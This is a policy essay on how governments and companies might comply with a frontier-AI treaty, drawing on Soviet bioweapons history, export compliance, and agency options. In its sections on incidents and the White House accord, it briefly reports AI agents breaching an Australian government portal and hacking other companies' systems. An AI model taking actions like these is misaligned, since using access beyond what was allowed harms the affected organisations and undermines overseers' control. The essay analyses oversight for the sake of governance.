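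Analysts can also see a building without knowing its purpose. American analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks in satellite images of Sverdlovsk, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly identified suspected weapons sites. Neither settled the argument, because an anthrax laboratory might be defensive and the trucks could have been responding to a natural outbreak.

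The best evidence that visibility mattered comes from inside the Politburo, which took up the biological program in 1986 because negotiations on chemical weapons had made foreign inspections likely. It set a timetable for destroying the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons. The military won repeated extensions, destruction apparently began only in late 1989, and advanced research continued throughout. The prospect of inspections constrained mostly the parts of the program that inspectors would have recognized.

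### Ignorance and weakness

Diplomats cannot apply a treaty to a program they do not know about. They may also help to conceal it, because a diplomat who believes a denial will repeat it with conviction and may persuade well-meaning foreigners to believe it too. The same problem can arise wherever officials hide programs from the people who answer for them abroad, as with Russia's undeclared nerve agents or, on a much smaller scale, the biodefense projects that American officials left out of their country's declarations.

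But ignorance explains the ordinary delegates' conduct better than their superiors'. Karpov knew that the reply to the 1990 protest was false. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the military had been willing to sign the BWC because, without inspections, nobody would find out if it kept the weapons. If he was right, the Foreign Ministry's leaders had a good idea of the deception from the start, and the secrecy mainly spared them the details.

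After the Soviet collapse, Russian diplomats knew about the program but had little power to act on what they knew. In 1992 Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the program and banned it by decree. According to The Spectator (1993), the Foreign Ministry then declared to the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree, although the British and American foreign ministers had written privately that they were still very concerned. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let foreign experts into the Defense Ministry's biological laboratories. By 1994, according to the University of Maryland slides, the military was reversing everything that Foreign Ministry negotiators conceded on biological weapons. The talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

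## Compliance departments inside AI companies

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so a government that promised other states to limit such training would depend on people it does not employ. The Soviet government, by contrast, owned the laboratories it hid from its diplomats. No treaty limits frontier AI today. The safety rules that developers follow come from domestic law, EU law or their own promises, and compliance staff turn these into instructions for engineers. The same staff would probably do this for a treaty's rules.

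### The exporters' model

Exporters have had compliance programs for decades. BIS, the American export licensing agency, advises that these programs include a written manual, training, records and audits. The law does not generally require a program, but a company that breaks the rules may get a smaller fine if it had a good one.

When a company gets a license to ship 1,000 H200 chips to China, for example, the license may require the buyer to screen the customers who rent them. The company's written policy forbids shipping until the compliance office releases the order, and its ordering software blocks the shipment until then. A named officer compares the buyer, the address and the quantity with the license and asks for the buyer's screening procedures. The company must keep the file for five years. Later, an auditor from outside the sales department picks some past shipments and checks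 whether the files justified releasing them. If 200 chips shipped before the buyer's procedures arrived, the company can report itself to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which usually reduces the penalty.

State Department rules require arms exporters to name an "empowered official" to sign license applications. This official must be free to look into any aspect of a sale and to refuse to sign without being penalized. On paper, this private employee has more power to block a sale than the department's own verification official has to block an American weapons program.

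Managers who badly want a sale can still get around a compliance department. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, secretly sold American technology to Iran for years. In 2012 Ashley Yablon, the general counsel of its American subsidiary, told the FBI that the company planned to hide the evidence. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 and promised to discipline the employees responsible, but paid most of them their full bonuses. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had to stop its main business within weeks. To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion, replaced its board and agreed to let the Commerce Department install a compliance team of its choosing for ten years.

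### What AI developers must do

| Rule | Legal force | Applies from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | August 2025 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | January 2027 | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 |
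| White House accord | Voluntary | September 2026 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

California's law follows the exporters' pattern fairly closely. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports and fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation.

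The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the magazine Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach to California, because the law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

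In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the code of practice is one accepted way to meet them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the European Commission its safety framework and a report on each of its riskiest models. It also makes particular managers responsible for the risks and gives them the resources to do the job. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but the Act still binds the company. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

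President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

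The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and the companies "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

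Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The government can still pressure the companies. In October its AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

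SB 53 mostly requires a developer to write its own safety rules and follow them, so a company that finds a rule too strict can publish a looser one if it explains the change. A treaty on frontier AI might also limit computing power or ban certain AI capabilities, which SB 53 does not do.

### When compliance departments change conduct

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded when Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964. The law did not specify how to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of 346 organizations, Edelman argued that such offices spread largely because they made an employer look attentive to the law, whether or not they changed whom it hired. Edelman and colleagues later found that in federal court rulings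 from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly accepted the existence of these offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

Employers had in effect helped write the standard by which the courts judged them. The same could easily happen with AI. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the document suggests that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress does that, it will start from what the companies already do.

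Edelman thought that even an officer hired for appearances may take the job seriously, and that employees may come to rely on that officer. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) tracked the results of diversity programs at 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and ratings of managers did the least to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the results produced the broadest gains, and training worked better in workplaces that had also done this. Employers that appointed someone may already have been more committed, but the study partly accounts for this by comparing each workplace with its own past.

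The best evidence on outside auditors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other engineers to recheck their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and that the factories then reduced their pollution. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the factories did before the experiment.

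Inspections seem to matter for voluntary promises too. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise where regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor record. None of these studies concerns a laboratory whose product changes every few months. Symbolic compliance is probably easier in AI, because an auditor can measure smoke more easily than a model's ability to deceive.

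### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger until it had adequate safeguards, and to pause if necessary. This policy has constrained the company at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Because of the policy, it released the model with stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous answers.

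According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, however, Anthropic did not run the filters on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all, for the eleven months until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in a risk report that August. A team that regularly checked whether the safeguards were running, as the accord now asks for, might have caught it in the first month.

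In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without governments' help. The argument is reasonable, but competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. The compliance staff lost their strongest rule because the company's leaders could rewrite it. Those leaders could not have rewritten a treaty, and a treaty that also bound competitors would have removed their main reason for wanting to.

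### The August risk report

Anthropic's policy now relies more on regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a critical review of part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence.

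In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor at less than two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

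Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt. Similarly, the British Cabinet was told that the Iraq war was lawful without receiving the advice that explained the opposing case. Soon afterwards, in an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on expected future models and not on what it had observed. METR's review may have prompted the change, but the company did not credit it.

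Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access as an evaluator. From August 12 to October 29, METR received scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and spoke to researchers, although Anthropic could turn down requests and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

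That is a dilemma, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would be unlikely to make anyone safer. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face a similar dilemma, but they report to an international body that can see more than the public does, whereas METR had no such body.

The terms of these reviews seem to be improving. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

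### OpenAI's reading of its own policy

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing it without them. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were meant for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

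OpenAI may have been right about what its drafters meant. But it was in the same position as the Pentagon's missile defense lawyers, who wrote the rules for the tests they were reviewing. As a result, the release went ahead on the company's preferred reading. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a watchdog that disagrees can do little except publicize its case.

### What gives an officer force

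A compliance officer who can only advise will usually lose an argument about a product the chief executive wants to launch. OpenAI has addressed this by giving its board's safety committee the power to delay a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell how seriously OpenAI's engineers take the committee.

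Access to the board helps a compliance department only if the board can prevail in a dispute with management. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, with most of the old board gone. Besides its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

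Employees often know of a problem before any auditor does. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the provision. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer in another department who notices that a filter is off must rely on weaker general protections.

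Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The Gujarat experiment supports this. So does METR's difficulty with the redactions, because an agency could read the evidence without publishing it. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, responded to calls for enforcement by saying existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

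Fines alone may not be enough. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million would cost the smallest of them at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, which a board would notice. ZTE changed because it faced losing its entire business. The EU comes closest to posing that threat, since the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. SB 53 provides only for fines, and the June order that took Anthropic's models offline was based on export law, not on any duty to follow a safety policy.

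## Which agencies would house compliance with an AI treaty

If governments agreed to limit frontier AI, each would need an agency to collect companies' reports, check them and answer the other parties' questions. No government has had to choose one yet, because as of December 2026 every plan for limiting frontier development by treaty is still a proposal, and existing agreements require much less.

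### What governments have agreed so far

The closest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries. It takes effect at least three months after five parties, including at least three council members, have ratified it. By October 23, 2026, the EU and 20 countries, including the United States and Britain, had signed it, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU. The convention can't take effect before 2027, and it doesn't limit the models that developers may train.

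When the EU ratified in May, it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so it did not need a new agency. Ukraine, which has signed but not ratified, promised only "other appropriate measures" for the private sector. The convention allows both approaches, so two parties to the same treaty could treat a company's training run very differently.

The United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue between the governments but did not mention a protocol (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, *China and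 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such a channel needs officials who can answer messages quickly, but it does not need inspectors.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. In that case, governments would probably assign compliance to existing agencies, because a new one takes years to staff.

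### What the proposals would require

Harold Koh, whose theory of internalization gives legal advisers a large role, argues with Walton in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology leaders' own warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint the rational choice for the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Under such constraints, someone in each government would have to write the reports and give the auditors access.

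*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from an Oxford research group, finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This gives some reason to doubt that they would restrict AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has written the most demanding proposal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" work that materially advances toward an AI capable of destroying humanity. MIRI describes the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses. International monitoring would cover any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Three ordinary servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would be enough. Article IV would also require a party to hand over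 copies of a declared model during training if the international agency requests them, and would allow the agency to order a pause.

A national agency would therefore need to find fairly small groups of chips, compel a company to give up its most valuable files and stop a run at short notice. It would also have to change its rules quickly. MIRI proposes letting the international agency's director-general alter the computing thresholds immediately for 30 days when delay would be dangerous. Most legislatures could not act that fast, so they would have to give the national agency the power to change its rules in advance. Otherwise national rules could lag for years, as many did after Novichok agents were added to the chemical weapons schedules.

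*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators oversee companies while an international organization certifies whole jurisdictions, as similar bodies do in civil aviation and shipping. Participating countries would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. A country with a weak regulator would then lose trade, which is a better incentive than most arms control treaties offer. Foreign inspectors would also have less need to enter leading laboratories, so companies would risk exposing fewer secrets.

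The international organization would rely mainly on the national regulator for information about training runs. Trade penalties would also be hard to use against the United States or China, because other countries depend on both for AI. The proposal covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to be slower and harder.

Other proposals would have the national agency issue licenses. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop that a control regime could track where advanced chips go, license the data centers used to train models, and monitor who trains very capable models. Officials could then inspect a data center before anyone used it, which should be easier than finding a training run already under way.

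An agency would also have to escort foreign inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created in 1988 for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It trained American inspectors, organized their visits to Soviet and later Russian sites, and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. Under the START I nuclear treaty, each side could keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. In 1998 the government merged the agency into the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose officials are among the few in the American government with experience of being inspected by a rival.

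The compliance work might continue indefinitely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it remains unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax the limits. The agency's scientists would presumably supply much of the evidence for that decision, so they would need to judge whether models had become safer as well as count chips.

### Comparing the possible hosts

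The grades below are rough judgments of each body's present position. "Standing" means its ability to win an argument with other departments.

| Possible host | Technical skill | Power to enter and inspect | Independence from AI promotion | Access to secret sites | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce: BIS | Good on chips, thin on models | Good for exports, little over training | Low | Low | Medium |
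| US Commerce: AI standards center | Good on models | None | Low | Low | Low |
| US State: arms control and emerging threats bureaus | Thin | None at home | Medium | Low | Low |
| US Energy | High | Its own sites | Low | High at its own sites | Medium |
| US Defense | Good on hosting inspectors | Its own sites | Low | High | High |
| New US agency | It would have to recruit | Up to Congress | Possibly high | Up to Congress | Low at first |
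| Britain: AI Security Institute | High | None | Low | Some | Medium |
| EU: AI Office | Medium | Documents and models | Medium | None | Medium |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Best on content | High over public services | Medium | Unclear | High |
| China: Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Good on data centers | High over civilian industry | Low | Some | Medium |

The Commerce Department is the most likely American host. Its licensing agency, BIS, knows who buys advanced chips, already collects chemical declarations and can punish exporters. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is the closest the United States has come to a declaration system for AI. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS never completed the rule. The host agency would need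 its powers from Congress, so that a new president could not revoke them on taking office.

BIS has few people who can test a model, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, has staff who can. The center, known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to demand entry or documents. Under its 2025 instructions, it must also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which would be awkward for an office carrying out an international limit. Commerce also promotes exports of American AI, so the secretary would have to enforce the treaty against companies whose exports the department was promoting.

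The State Department's treaty experience is in its Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, but its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is responsible for AI. The department formally notified Congress of the new bureau in March 2026. According to teiss, its five offices cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of both bureaus, told the Senate that the new bureau leads the department's work on AI threats to national security, including "imposing costs on adversaries" who misuse AI. It also has some experience of treaty verification, since DiNanno credited it with work on a recent American inspection of a Chinese research station under the Antarctic Treaty.

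That experience would help with a Chinese data center but not an American one, because DiNanno describes the bureau's job as watching other countries. The bureau's standing is also doubtful, since in July Quartz cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks with China. The State Department will probably be the official point of contact under any treaty, but it would get its facts from other departments.

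The Department of Energy has more technical skill than any other American department. Its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and many of their scientists have clearances for nuclear weapons work. But the department also develops AI and is a major customer for it, so it would be overseeing a technology it has an interest in promoting. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought it had neglected safety. Regulation went to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the promotion went to a research agency that later became part of Energy.

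That history is the best argument for a new AI agency. The nuclear commission issues licenses, and its inspectors work full-time at the power plants they oversee. Its members have fixed terms, although these offer weaker protection than they once seemed to, since Trump dismissed a member in June 2025. On the day State notified Congress of its new bureau, the White House published a four-page framework urging lawmakers not to create any federal agency to regulate AI (ABC Audio, *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, 2026). Congress has other proposals, including a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and a federal framework from OpenAI that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision.

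The Defense Department could use its Defense Threat Reduction Agency to escort inspectors at its own sites, and it has the standing to win most arguments with other departments. But it would be a poor choice to run the whole compliance system because it wants the most capable models for itself.

### Britain, the EU and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best government specialists in testing frontier models, and works with the intelligence agencies on security. But it depends on developers' cooperation and belongs to the department that promotes the technology industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation would be a better legal model. It is a separate statutory body that runs Britain's domestic nuclear safeguards, and its inspectors have the right to enter sites. Britain could combine the two by giving a statutory regulator the power to enter sites and having the institute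 test models for it.

The EU is further along than either Britain or the United States because it already has something close to a training declaration. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office handles these notices. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for such models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, including through its source code.

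The EU's AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market. A developer that trained a model in Europe and used it only for its own research might not have to give notice, and the Act gives the AI Office no clear right to search a data center for such a model. The EU has stronger powers over nuclear material, because the Euratom treaty of 1957 lets the Commission's own inspectors enter civilian nuclear sites in every member state. An AI treaty would need similar powers, which the member states would have to grant.

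China has several possible hosts and may not have chosen among them. A source quoted by Reuters in July said Beijing would need about a month of internal consultations to decide which ministries to send to the AI talks. One of the possible hosts, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an office of the Communist Party, which gives it more weight than an ordinary regulator. Since 2023 it has been able to require providers of public AI services to explain their training data and algorithms. But it uses this power largely to control content, and the rules don't cover models that a company or laboratory never offers to the public.

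The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology would be better at counting chips. It oversees telecommunications and already handles China's chemical declarations, so its officials know how to collect figures for an international organization. But the ministry's main task is to make Chinese industry grow. Neither body could easily question a project that the Party's top leaders had approved.

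### One training run

Suppose a treaty requires parties to declare every training run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, an invented threshold between the EU's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 begins to cover a developer. Suppose also that the Commerce Department oversees compliance in the United States, and that a developer must file 30 days before starting a run.

An American company plans to train a model for 60 days on 50,000 H100s that it rents in Ohio. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Training rarely uses a chip's full capacity, so this example assumes 40 percent. Together the chips perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ a day. The run passes the threshold on its thirtieth day and ends at about 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. At the same rate per chip, a room with 16 H100s would need about 250 years to reach the threshold, so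 officials could safely ignore small installations as long as nobody linked many of them together.

The company's engineers make this calculation first, and they could get it wrong. They might plan 4 × 10²⁵ operations of initial training, followed by 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. If the treaty counts these as two runs, neither needs a declaration. MIRI's draft defines initial training and later training separately, so its thresholds would have to cover this case. A simpler rule would add up all the computation that went into one model. The company might also switch to eight-bit numbers and claim that each operation counts for less. MIRI's draft addresses this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

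The compliance officer then files the declaration with BIS. The officer relies on the engineers' figures and may face a chief executive who does not want competitors to learn of the run. The data center's owner has less reason to hide the run and should therefore file a second report. The owner would report renting out 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If the developer declared nothing, BIS would notice that the chips could have performed twice the threshold amount of computation and ask what they were used for.

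The developer might answer, perhaps truthfully, that it had used them to run finished models for customers, which doesn't count as training. To check this, BIS would need records from the machines and engineers from the standards center to read them. If the data center were in Malaysia, BIS might never see the owner's report. The treaty would have to specify whether the developer's country or the data center's country declares the run, and the safest rule would be to require both to declare it.

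Once BIS accepts the declaration, the State Department sends it to the international body. The danger at this stage is political. Energy or Defense might object that the declaration reveals a secret project. The White House might hold it back during trade talks, much as the United States and China have both suspended export controls as part of a bargain. If the run took place at a classified site for an intelligence agency, BIS might never have received a declaration.

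The international body might then ask for a copy of the partly trained model. The company could sue to protect its trade secrets, and Congress might have given the president the right to refuse the request, as it did with chemical inspections. If the body received the copy and found a dangerous ability on day 40, it could order a pause, but an American official would have to enforce it. BIS can stop a shipment and, since June, has claimed power over foreigners' access to a model. Neither power clearly covers an American company training a model in Ohio for its own use. Unless Congress had passed a new law, the company could finish the run while its lawyers contested the order.

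### One agency or several

Speed is a strong reason to use one agency. A 60-day training run could begin and end between two annual reports like those chemical companies file. If Commerce needed the agreement of State, Energy and Defense before filing, the model might be finished before the international body heard of it. Divided responsibility also makes it easier to lose track of a case, as when the plan to recreate Russian anthrax passed unnoticed from the CIA to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

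On the other hand, if one agency handled compliance, a president who wanted to suppress a declaration would have to persuade only its head, and companies that wanted a generous counting method would have to win over only one set of officials. Specialization is another reason to divide the work, because no civilian agency is likely to get free access to weapons laboratories. The United States already divides its reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects information from the plants it licenses, Commerce from other companies, and Energy and Defense from their own sites, while State handles the diplomacy. This works fairly well for a civilian industry whose sites are large and change slowly.

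A government could file almost as quickly as if one agency acted alone and still let other departments review the company's declaration. It could make one agency responsible for filing by a fixed date and send copies to the other departments on the day the declaration arrived. As in export licensing, a department that did not respond by the deadline would be treated as consenting. A department that objected would have to attach its objection to the filing and could not delay the filing.

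For the United States, this would probably mean BIS collecting the declarations, the standards center checking the calculations, State answering foreign governments, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency escorting inspectors. These offices already exist and could start within months if Congress gave them the powers. The weakness is that Commerce would count the computation of companies whose exports it promotes. An independent commission would be better able to refuse these companies, but it would have to hire its engineers from them, and it might take years to become good enough to catch a dishonest one.

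## Whether treaty compliance would reach military and intelligence AI

The agencies that might count training runs for an AI treaty would start with companies. But armed forces and intelligence services already use frontier models and could train their own, often on networks that civilian officials are not allowed to access. A rival government would worry more about these programs than about a commercial chatbot, so a treaty that left them out would give it little reassurance. The AI laws that governments have agreed on so far exclude most of these programs.

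### What the law excludes

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this exclusion.

Recital 24, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives two reasons for excluding military and national security AI: the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is supposedly the better framework for regulating lethal force. The first reason left lawmakers little choice. The second would be more convincing if international law had a specific rule on autonomous weapons.

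Suppose a European defense ministry buys a general-purpose model and has a contractor retrain it on secret data to plan air strikes. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about the original model, because the developer also sells it to the public, but not about the retrained system. If the police later borrow that system to investigate smugglers, the AI Act applies to the new use and the police must make the system comply. But a regulator would hear of the loan only if somebody reported it. An intelligence agency that trained its own model would have a further exemption, since the Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service.

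The convention on AI and human rights, which has not yet taken effect, excludes at least as much. The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) excludes national defense entirely. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. An explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the convention still covers ordinary police work and civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The wording on defense comes from the Council's own statute, so the convention's negotiators may have had little choice either.

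The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to have an independent oversight body with adequate powers and expertise, and to report to the other parties on how it applies the convention. But because of the national security clause, the oversight body would have no right under the convention to ask which models an intelligence service was using, and the party could leave the service out of its report. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the clause as a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because human rights treaties still bind an intelligence service that uses AI. *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes* (Jurić, 2024) finds broad exceptions in both the Act and the convention, covering private companies as well as public bodies.

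Proposals for stronger treaties differ on military programs. The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries' regulators covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate no matter what AI its armed forces trained. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any linked group of chips above a certain size, which, as written, includes a defense ministry's. The compliance office would then have a legal claim to see everything, but the ministry could still keep its inspectors out.

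### Obstacles to inspection

Only people with the right security clearance can enter a classified data center. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. government could clear a few American inspectors in advance, but foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get clearance. If the work belonged to a special access program, even a cleared official would need separate permission from the people running the program.

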